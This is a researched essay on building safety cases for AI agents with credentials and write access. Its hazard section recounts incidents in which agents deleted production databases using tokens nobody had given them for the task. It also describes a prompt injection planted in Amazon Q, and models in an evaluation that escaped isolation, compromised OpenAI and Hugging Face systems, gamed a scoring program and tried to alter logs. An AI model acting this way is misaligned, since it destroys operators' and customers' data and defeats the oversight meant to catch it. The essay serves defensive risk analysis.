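# Safety cases for AI agents that hold credentials and write access

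## What a safety case is, and what write access changes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft write them. Usually the developer makes the argument, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a board or a regulator decides whether the system may run. Since 2024 researchers and AI companies have applied the method to AI models. It is also useful for AI agents, which are language models together with the software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. Some agents hold passwords or keys that let them change a company's data, code or servers, and anyone who leaves such an agent running overnight should be able to explain why that is safe enough.

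The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases from the University of York. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules for their products, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail. Under the safety case approach, a system counts as unsafe until the company makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Britain wrote this requirement into its offshore regulations in 1992. Defence and aerospace also adopted safety cases, and by 2014 about three quarters of UK military aircraft had one in a graphical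 format called Goal Structuring Notation.

How well safety cases work is less certain than their wide use suggests. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the method, though most practitioners think it effective. Critics say that a good case is so hard to write and review that the finished document can give false comfort. Safety engineers call this failure "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a conclusion without testing it.

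### Claims, arguments and evidence

In an invented example, a car-rental booking company has an agent that makes 400 write actions a day, 8 of them on the production database, which holds customers' live bookings. The agent's credentials last 15 minutes, the company takes a snapshot of the database every hour, and the owner tolerates at most one unrecoverable loss of booking data in ten years.

Applied to the agent, that tolerance becomes a claim that the agent will cause no more than one such loss in ten years. A record showing that staff restored the database from a snapshot last month is evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for instance that staff will notice a bad write while a good snapshot still exists. Without the argument, the record shows only that a restore worked on one day. People skip the argument surprisingly often. Feakins and colleagues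 criticize a framework by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) makes the gap harder to overlook, because its users draw the argument as a diagram. A goal is a claim that the author must show to be true. A strategy explains how the author breaks a goal into smaller ones. Context fixes the setting in which a goal applies, and an assumption is something the author takes as true without proving it. At the bottom of the diagram sit the solutions, which are references to data or results and never further claims. For the invented company, one thread of the diagram might run:

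- Goal: the agent causes at most one unrecoverable loss of booking data in ten years (context: the present production database, with hourly snapshots).
- Strategy: argue separately over each way in which a write could destroy bookings (assumption: the list of ways is complete).
- Solution: the report of the latest test in which staff restored the database from a snapshot.

A real case would have a layer of smaller goals between the strategy and the solution, but three lines are enough to find the weak spot. Suppose the agent's credential also permits it to delete snapshots, and nobody put that on the list. Then even a perfect restore test would not support the goal. Safety engineers call a specific doubt like this a defeater, and whoever writes the case has to answer it or accept it openly.

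### Agents and their credentials

The language model inside an agent only produces text. The harness is the software that passes the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. When the model outputs a request to change a booking, the harness turns the request into a database command. The database requires a credential, which is a secret or token that a system accepts as proof that the sender may act. A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits.

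People often confuse authentication, which establishes who is making a request, with authorisation, which determines what they may do. The invented company's database first checks that a request comes from the booking agent, then checks whether that agent may delete a table. If someone gave the agent permissions that are too broad, a disastrous command would pass both checks, so a login system that works perfectly is weak evidence of safety.

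Often the agent has no authority of its own and uses that of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) analyses an office assistant of this kind, which can read and change the user's calendar and mailbox, read documents in every workspace the user belongs to, and send messages as the user. According to the paper, the most damaging prompt-injection attacks in benchmarks of agent security involve comparable email and scheduling tools. In these attacks, text that the agent reads makes it follow instructions from someone other than its principal. The credential is still genuine and the action is still within scope, so checking them does not reveal that the agent is carrying out someone else's wishes.

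One partial remedy is to record both the agent and the human whose authority it uses. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a compound identity that ties the two together, so the audit trail leads back to a person. This helps with accountability after harm occurs but does less to prevent it, because an agent misled by a stranger's text still acts under the right person's name.

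### Why write access differs from read access

Write access is permission to create, change or delete data, code, settings or infrastructure, or to send something that nobody can take back. An agent that can only read may breach confidentiality by disclosing what it reads. Write access also puts at risk the data's integrity (whether they are correct) and availability (whether they are there when someone needs them). Loss of availability is easy to notice. If the example company's booking table vanishes, people will call within minutes. But if the agent enters wrong return dates for three weeks, nobody may notice, and every hourly snapshot taken since the first error will contain wrong dates too.

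Read access alone can cause irreversible harm, since a leaked customer list stays leaked. Write access can also let an agent destroy the means of repair, as when it deletes both data and backups. At a company such as PocketOS, that deletion can stop its customers' work as well as its own. Writes also vary widely in how easily they can be undone. Staff can reverse an edit to a draft in a second, but they can't reverse the effect of an email telling a customer that her car booking no longer exists once she has read it. She is a third party who never chose to deal with an agent, and restoring the database will not get her a car that afternoon.

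At scientific facilities, an agent's write access can have physical effects. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent that controls instruments as "a fallible operator" and leaving final authority with the existing machine-protection systems. A gateway in the control system would give the agent access to a named set of variables, read-only by default, and allow writes only to the channels that a particular workflow needs. The paper recommends enforcing the boundary between reading and writing at this gateway, with checks inside the agent's own tools as a second layer.

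Read access and write access are harder to separate on an ordinary computer. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default limits on Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex may write only to parts of the project folder, may read most of the machine, and has no network access. OpenAI acknowledges that some readable files may contain keys to other services. If an agent finds such a key and can also reach the service, it gains write access that nobody meant to grant. A change to a file inside the permitted folder can also take effect outside the sandbox later, when another program runs that file. A claim that an agent has only read access therefore needs evidence about what the agent can reach.

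Scripts already make routine changes to production systems, but agents behave differently. *Decentralized Granular Access Control* argues that scheduled jobs and deployment pipelines were given access because they are deterministic, so a reviewer who has read the script knows what it will do. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, and what it can achieve depends on its reasoning as well as its tools. The paper also says that agents violate every assumption of the older trust model. That seems too strong, because a narrow credential limits the worst an agent can do, just as it would for a script, even if nobody can predict which of the permitted actions the agent will take. But safety then depends far more on the permissions, so the paper calls for stricter authorisation as the risk of a write rises, up to approval by several people.

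### How safety cases reached AI

Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI helped bring the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective has to concern an outcome, because a system can follow a standard or be tested with the best techniques and still be dangerous. Their sample objective is to keep the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year, and their sample argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried.

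Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024. All this work was aimed at frontier AI developers. Buhl and colleagues cover only catastrophic risks, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and their definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that build products on someone else's model. The invented car-rental company is outside both limits. It can use the same form of argument, but it can't rely on the claim that the model is too weak to do harm, because it deliberately gave the agent the power to delete bookings.

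Feakins and colleagues argue that work on AI safety cases has borrowed the name from other industries but few of the techniques. The founding papers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, and that justification holds only if the techniques carry over. An established safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired, whereas the AI versions mostly defend a decision to deploy by reporting that tests of the finished model found nothing bad. In aerospace, the argument that an engine is safe rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues also object to definitions of harm that begin at billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, and ask whether a model with a misspecified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage passes the threshold.

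They propose ordinary risk management instead. Developers list the hazards (potential sources of harm), eliminate those they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and write down what remains. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain the usual test is "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner can stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

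This criticism is fair about what Buhl and colleagues emphasize, but slightly unfair if it means they omitted the point. They mention that some industries begin the case before development and keep it up to date, and they say deployment is only their main example. The criticism has to be adapted for a company that deploys an agent, because the company did not train the model and has little access to evidence about how the developer did. The early decisions the company does control are which credentials to issue, with what scope, and what can be restored afterwards. A case that rests on those decisions is closer to the aerospace model than one that reports three months of testing without incident.

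The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise do not seem to have published a direct reply. The closest thing to one is *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* by Long (2026), from York's own safety-assurance community. Long doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply these methods to advanced AI, or whether they work there. Long argues that trying to apply them raises unsolved scientific questions from agent foundations, the theory of what agents and goals are. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on systems that are neither deterministic nor well understood. For a booking agent, the objection matters most if the safety case relies on claims about what the model will try to do. An argument based on what the agent's credentials permit mostly avoids the problem, at least while the permissions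 hold.

According to Long, safety engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use and leave deliberate attacks to others. Feakins and colleagues likewise describe safety cases and security cases as historically separate fields. But when an agent reads incoming email as part of its intended use, a stranger's message may steer it, so its safety case has to cover accidents and attacks together.

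### OpenAI's guidelines, and the search for a published case

On 28 September 2026, two months after its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines on what safety cases should contain. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out both internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

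Within that scope, the guidelines are fairly demanding. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes a rule that someone from another team must write a dissent looking for flaws in the case, which the training team must then answer. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run, and training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought full adoption would be a large improvement but doubted that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A company deploying an agent could copy the dissent and the veto almost unchanged, but the guidelines don't cover which databases the agent should be able to write to.

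By 18 November OpenAI was describing its safety cases differently. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the processes it has already introduced, and requires a safety review before a model passes from research to use by employees, and again before release. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI also says that outside assessments of its models "during training and internal use" complement its safety cases, which may mean the cases now cover more than training. Credentials become a serious concern with internal use, because employees can give a model access to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports from the same post.

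As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a full safety case for a deployed agent that holds credentials, though companies may well keep such documents private. Companies do publish descriptions of their controls. OpenAI, for example, has explained how it combines sandboxing, automatic review and a separate identity for each agent to run persistent agents in-house. Such a description could supply evidence for a safety case, but it lacks a claim that the risk is acceptable and an argument for that claim.

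The closest published attempt is a template in *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of how a deployment's rules affect the behaviour of several agents working together. The template has places for the hazard, the claims, the evidence, the defeaters and the monitoring duties. The paper's procedure certifies a rule only if failures in adversarial trials stay below a stated limit, and any change to the model, prompt, resources or rule requires recertification. According to the paper, its benchmark numbers do not carry over to other deployments, so owners have to rerun the trials on their own systems.

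## Finding the hazards: how agents with write access have done damage

A safety case covers only the hazards that someone has written down. The diagram for the invented car-rental company included the assumption that its list of destructive writes was complete. Past incidents are a good place to start compiling such a list, because they often involve combinations of ordinary faults that designers don't anticipate, such as a token for managing web domains that can also delete a database.

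To turn an incident into a hazard, the writer of the safety case records the agent's task, what it could reach, what it did, why nothing stopped it and how much staff could restore. The writer then describes the condition that made the damage possible, without product names and in terms that apply to the owner's own system. For example, the incident "An agent deleted a company's database" might yield the hazard "The agent can read a file that holds a production credential", which an engineer can check for in an afternoon.

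It helps to sort the incidents by cause, since a safeguard against one cause may do nothing about another:

- Agent's mistake: the agent does the task it has, but gets something wrong, such as the target of a command.
- Prompt injection: a stranger's text steers the agent.
- Uninstructed action: the agent takes a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker directed it to take.
- Stolen credential: an outsider obtains the credential and uses it, perhaps without involving the agent at all.

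Mistakes and uninstructed actions are easy to confuse, and some incidents involve both. A useful test is whether the owner would still object if the agent had acted on the target it intended. If so, the action was uninstructed.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database on Railway, a cloud platform. Most later reports draw on *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

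According to Crane, the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before releasing them to customers. It ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane does not explain, and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a token for the deletion in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and its staff did not know that it permitted every operation on Railway's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the platform.

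The agent then made a single API call. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds, with no confirmation step. The volume held both production data and its own backups, so the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database but remained in the payment system, which was still billing them.

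Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane gave the same figure, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). By then about two days had passed since the deletion, although Crane writes that he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of it. Most of the delay therefore came before Cooper's team and Crane connected.

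### Where the accounts conflict

Some reports describe the token differently. In Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent has access to Railway through an API key from the start and misreads an instruction to clean up unused resources. Neither detail is in Crane's post. In Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found the token on the user's machine. That fits Crane's version, since the unrelated file could easily have been on that machine. Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI was "granted" a token with full permissions, which may have added to the confusion. But Railway's changelog of 1 May (2026) again describes a token that the agent found.

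Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Both seem partly right. The narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, but Abdelwahab mentions none that limit the holder to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But PocketOS wanted the token for its services' domains, presumably in production, and a production token might have allowed the deletion anyway.

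The reports also differ on how much data came back. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". Both match the situation on Saturday, when Crane had only the old backup. But Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Crane wrote that Railway had "recovered the data (thank God!)", in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The agreement between Crane and Abdelwahab is good evidence that the deleted data came back. Neither says how many records were recovered, so small gaps are possible, for instance in bookings the firms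 took while working from the old copy.

PocketOS therefore recovered from copies it did not know it had. If Crane had written a safety case the day before, he could not have cited those copies as evidence, and an honest case would have had to treat deleting that volume as losing three months' bookings.

### Why the safeguards failed together

Cursor's built-in instructions contained rules against destructive actions, and PocketOS had added its own for the project. Crane counts these as two safeguards that failed simultaneously. But both depended on the same model following written instructions, so a single lapse by the model was enough to defeat both. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. Crane concludes that the API and the token system have to enforce the limits, because a model can ignore an instruction.

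The most widely quoted part of the story is the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as an admission on the record, but a language model composes such explanations after the event, and they may not match what led to the action. The token's permissions and the API call are more useful for a hazard list because an engineer can verify them.

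If the agent really did guess that the deletion would affect only staging, the PocketOS incident was partly a mistake about the target. But even deleting only staging data would have been an action nobody instructed, so the incident belongs under uninstructed actions.

Railway changed its API within days. Volume deletions through the API now take effect after 48 hours, as they already did in the company's web dashboard, and customers can undo them in the meantime. Railway also delays deleting the backups, and it promised to make clearer what each token can do. Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is plausible for deleting a whole volume, but an agent with a database credential can still empty the tables inside a volume, and the 48-hour delay would not help with that.

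The hazard was visible before the agent acted on it. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, another Railway customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the API documentation stated, and that the recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Crane later found a similar warning about the backups in Railway's documentation. Someone compiling a hazard list should therefore check the documentation of the services the agent can reach for irreversible operations.

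### Mistakes in the course of an assigned task

In late July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure. Within about ten minutes the agent had wiped all 22 tables. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes the incident in detail, based on the developer's Reddit post. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma needed a scratch database, which it erased at the start of each run. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma erased that database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of files, so two tables missing from those files disappeared altogether.

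The developer lost users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, then recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other copies. Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The agent may just as easily have put the right address in the wrong field, but the hazard is the same in both cases. An approval gate, which holds an action until a person or a separate system permits it, might not have caught the error, because the command was meant to compare two structures and a hurried reviewer could easily have taken it for a harmless read.

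People disagree about where the fault lies. Antipov blames the access as well as the model, because the agent could run dangerous commands on the live database without isolation, a restricted role or manual confirmation. Prisma's own view, published in Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), is that such losses are failures of tools and that agents merely "stumble into the pitfalls faster". Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma that needs no scratch database, which would remove this particular hazard. But Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the production keys from connecting to the database directly. The invented car-rental company shares that problem with the developer, because its agent also needs a credential that can change the live database.

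Alexey Grigorev lost a database after a misunderstanding with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. He was using the agent to move one website onto the same infrastructure as another. The agent worked through Terraform, which creates and destroys servers and databases according to a written description. Grigorev forgot to upload the file that records what already exists, so the agent created duplicates. When he supplied the file, he expected the agent to go on removing the duplicates. Instead, it destroyed everything the file described, including the other website, a database with two and a half years of records and the snapshots he had counted on. Amazon's support staff restored the data in about a day.

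Grigorev was partly responsible, as he acknowledged. Claude had advised against combining the two sites, and he had let the agent run the commands without reviewing each plan. The incident still adds a hazard to the list, because the agent's tool acted on a description whose contents the operator had misjudged. As in the PocketOS deletion, one operation destroyed both the data and the nearest backups, and the customer depended on the provider to recover the data.

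All of these agents ran Claude models, but the hazard is probably not specific to Claude. *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes how a user lost a whole database while an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to reset an administrator's password. One user's unverified account can't establish how often such losses happen, but it is reason enough not to treat switching models as a safeguard.

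### Planted instructions and stolen credentials

The other two causes involve someone who intends harm. In July 2025 an outsider inserted an instruction into a release of Amazon's Q Developer, a coding agent that runs inside an editor, telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the release and reported that an error in the inserted code had kept it from running. Prompt injection usually arrives in an email or document that the agent reads at work, whereas this text came inside the software, but the hazard is similar. At the car-rental company, such an instruction would more likely arrive in a customer's message about a booking, so a hazard list for that agent should include every field in which outsiders can write.

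A thief who has the credential can use it without persuading the agent to do anything. On 21 October 2026 Railway, the platform in the PocketOS case, disclosed that an outsider may have obtained secrets its customers had stored there. According to Datta's *Railway's security incident* (2026), a guide published by Prisma, those secrets often include database passwords and keys to other services, and in some cases the outsider may have seen them unencrypted. Railway cancelled the API and project tokens that predated the incident. Some developers reported unexpected use of their keys to AI services, but two days after the disclosure Railway had not published a root cause or the number of affected accounts.

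The theft does not seem to have involved an agent. The hazard belongs on the list because an agent's credentials have to be stored somewhere, and a thief who uses them directly bypasses the harness and every check in it. Credentials that last 15 minutes, like those at the car-rental company, are of little use to a thief an hour later. The company must still identify the secret its systems use to issue new ones and who could steal it.

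### Agents under evaluation

The best-known uninstructed actions of 2026 came from agents that no customer was using. In July, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, and it attributes the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally. The tasks involved hacking, but OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the tasks' goals, so they count as uninstructed.

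*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The incident involved about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes from 7 to 13 July. The agents spent several days trying to trick the evaluation's scoring program into accepting cheated answers, and some of their efforts included attempts to tamper with logs. This adds two hazards to the list: agents meant to work separately may find a way to cooperate, and an agent may be able to alter the records that would reveal what it did.

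The investigators saw only part of what happened because OpenAI had asked them to examine that one week, Fortune (2026) reported. The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI also failed to act on several warning signs, and its agents accessed other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). For a hazard list, the missed warnings may matter as much as the breach, because monitoring doesn't protect anyone if people don't respond to it.

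This incident is weak evidence about how often a deployed agent would attack something. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and set tasks that called for hacking skills, and it argues in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. An agent in training also differs from a deployed one, because the developer is still changing the model and may never release the version that misbehaved. Evaluations and training runs can show what a model is able to do, while incidents in deployment, such as those at PocketOS and on Grigorev's websites, show harm under conditions closer to the owner's own. The writer of a safety case should record which kind of evidence supports each hazard.

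Deployment is not always safer than evaluation. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation had to break through controls to reach other companies' systems, but an operator gives a deployed agent its access on the first day. The PocketOS agent also used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, while doing routine work in a commercial product. The owner of a booking agent therefore has reason to take that hazard seriously even if they set aside the Hugging Face breach.

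### What incident collections can show

Public collections of AI incidents make it easier to find cases like these, but an owner can't use them to estimate how likely each hazard is, because they list failures without the number of actions that went well. For the invented company, 8 production writes a day come to about 29,200 in ten years, the period in which the owner tolerates one unrecoverable loss. Suppose a collection listed 20 unrecoverable deletions by agents. If agents everywhere had made 200,000 production writes over the period it covers, the rate would be one in 10,000, and the company should expect about three such losses in ten years. If they had made 200 million, the rate would be one in ten million, and the company should expect about 0.003 losses. Nobody publishes the total number of writes, so the list of 20 is consistent with either rate.

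The count of failures is unreliable. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, but a company that restores a table from last night's snapshot has no reason to tell anyone. AI companies see much that the public does not. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Even publicly reported incidents are hard to count, because the AI Incident Database, a public collection, groups similar incidents under the first one reported.

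Several reports may also rely on one witness. The three reports listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the entry on the Opus 5 case, are the developer's Reddit post and two write-ups. One write-up places the event in early August, but Antipov had already published an account of it on 30 July.

Much of the technical detail comes from companies with something to sell. Madden's explanation of the scratch database leads to an advertisement for a version without one, and Datta's guide to Railway's security incident includes instructions for moving to Prisma's own services. In his account of the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own tools for agents and claims that their fixed set of functions makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". These companies know their systems well and may be the only ones able to explain a failure, so their accounts of the cause deserve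 more weight than their claims to have solved the problem.

Collections also favour damage that people notice. The cases above are mostly sudden deletions, and none resembles the booking agent that enters wrong return dates for three weeks. To find the quieter hazards, the company has to go through each operation that its credentials permit and ask what would happen if the agent performed it on the wrong record, with the wrong values or many times over. The documented incidents supply these first entries:

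| Hazard | Cause | Missing safeguard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can read a powerful credential meant for another purpose | Uninstructed action (PocketOS) | A token limited to its purpose, stored where the agent cannot read it | The agent deleted the production database, and rental firms had no current bookings |
| One operation destroys both the data and its backups | Uninstructed action (PocketOS) | Known backups beyond the credential's reach, and delayed deletion | PocketOS worked from a three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the data about two days later |
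| A command that seems harmless erases the database it is given | Agent's mistake (Opus 5) | A separate test database and a restricted role on the live one | The agent wiped 22 tables, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content |
| The agent's tool acts on a description that covers more than the operator realises | Mistakes by the agent and its operator (Grigorev) | Protection against deletion, and human review of each plan | Two websites went down, and Amazon restored the data in about a day |
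| Outsiders can put text where the model treats it as an instruction | Prompt injection (Amazon Q) | Review of software changes, and limits on what the agent can delete | An error kept the planted instruction from running |
| Agents get out of isolation, cooperate and try to alter logs | Uninstructed action during an evaluation (Hugging Face) | Stronger isolation, and staff who act on warnings | The agents compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face |
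| An outsider steals stored credentials and uses them directly | Stolen credential (Railway, October 2026) | Unclear, as Railway had published no root cause two days after disclosure | Customers had to replace their secrets, and some reported unexpected use of their keys |

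## Setting the boundary and building the argument

Nearly every hazard in that table depends on something outside the language model, such as a token's permissions or a database tool's side effects. Before writing any claims, whoever writes a safety case has to decide which components outside the model, and which people, to count as part of the system.

### What belongs inside the boundary

For the invented car-rental company, the record of the system might look like this:

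| Part of the system | What the company writes down | What could go wrong if the author left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and whether the supplier can change it without notice | An upgrade could change the agent's behaviour while its permissions stay the same |
| Harness | Its version, its standing instructions and the tool calls it refuses | Someone could switch off a check that the argument depends on |
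| Tools | Every tool, with its side effects on data | A tool for comparing databases could erase one, as in the Opus 5 case |
| Credentials | The scope and lifetime of each, plus any other secret the agent can read | The agent could use a token meant for another purpose, as at PocketOS |
| Systems within reach | The production database, the snapshots, the email service and whatever these can change in turn | A harmless-looking message could set off a change elsewhere |
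| Principals | The company, and the staff whose authority the agent uses | Nobody could say whose instructions the agent should follow |
| People who approve and respond | Who approves writes, who receives alerts at 3 a.m. and who can restore the database | Alerts could reach someone with no authority to stop the agent |

The systems within an agent's reach are the hardest to record, because a system that the agent can write to may be able to change others. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gives an example from the company's own operations. Anthropic had an agent that helped staff handle incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack and create documents, but it could not edit or delete anything. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During a later incident,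 the agent found the cause before the human responder arrived, and used Slack to ask another agent, which could submit changes to the company's code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production, and no harm followed.

Nominally, the first agent could do little more than send messages. Anthropic had judged that the worst outcome would be some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel, and had not considered a request for new code. An author can avoid such a gap by following each permission outwards and asking what the recipient of a write can do with it. The search can stop at a system that cannot cause the loss in question, or at a check the agent cannot bypass.

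Clinton recommends asking four things about any agent: what untrusted content it takes in, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and how well staff can observe it. The answers make a good first draft of the boundary. But the questions leave out what staff could restore after any damage and which model is running. The model matters because a new one changed the behaviour of Anthropic's agent.

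Some parts of the system are beyond the company's control. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supplier may update a model without notice, so the configuration may change after the company has assessed it. The company also can't inspect its cloud provider's off-site copies. The safety case's author should record such things as assumptions and name an employee to check on them, because leaving them out would make the argument look stronger than it is.

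### Why a case about the model is not enough

Suppose tests show that a model issues a destructive database command once in every 1,000 production writes. If the agent's credential does not permit deletion, the database rejects the command and the invented company loses nothing. If the credential permits everything, the company can expect such a command to run about every 125 days, or 29 times in ten years. The model is the same in both cases, so the owner can't tell which one applies by testing the model alone.

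Lee and colleagues add that prompts, tools and users' working habits affect a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety separately from them. Even OpenAI, which trains its own models, ties safety cases to particular uses. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company requires researchers to link every job in which a model works as an agent to an approved safety case. A supplier's test results still belong in the booking agent's case, but as evidence for a lower-level claim about how the model behaves.

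### A top claim that can fail

Nobody can test the claim that an agent is safe, because no result would clearly contradict it. Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which helps only after someone has decided what risk is unacceptable. Lee and colleagues call the unqualified claim an absolute safety claim and treat it as a placeholder for more specific claims. A marginal claim instead states that the system is at least as safe as the one it replaces. But Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often compared a system with a baseline without setting a threshold or saying whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe.

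A testable claim specifies a loss, a rate, a period and the conditions under which it holds. The invented company's owner has already chosen a limit of at most one unrecoverable loss in ten years.

Restoring from an hourly snapshot discards up to an hour of new bookings. If those counted as unrecoverable, one restore could use up the whole ten-year allowance. So the company defines a loss as an event in which at least one confirmed booking disappears or becomes wrong, and staff cannot rebuild it from the snapshots, the payment records or the confirmation emails. This definition is lenient, because it does not count a booking that takes two days to rebuild, even if the customer arrives before then. Covering such delays would require a second top claim about how long bookings may be unavailable.

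Eight production writes a day add up to 29,200 in ten years, so one loss in that period is a rate of about 3.4 per 100,000 writes.

That figure is an average, and "at most one" could mean something stricter. If losses occur independently at exactly this rate, the company has about a 26% chance of two or more losses in ten years. An owner who wants to be 95% sure of no more than one loss in that time needs a rate of about 1.2 in 100,000. The hypothetical owner accepts the average, and whoever writes the case should record that choice.

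The target also depends on which writes can destroy bookings. The agent makes another 392 writes a day outside the production database, and the company should not assume they are harmless, because the PocketOS agent was working in staging when it deleted production data. If all 400 daily writes could destroy bookings, the ten-year total would rise to 1.46 million and the tolerable rate would fall to about 0.07 in 100,000, which is fifty times stricter. The company may use the easier target only if it can show that the other 392 writes cannot affect the bookings or their copies.

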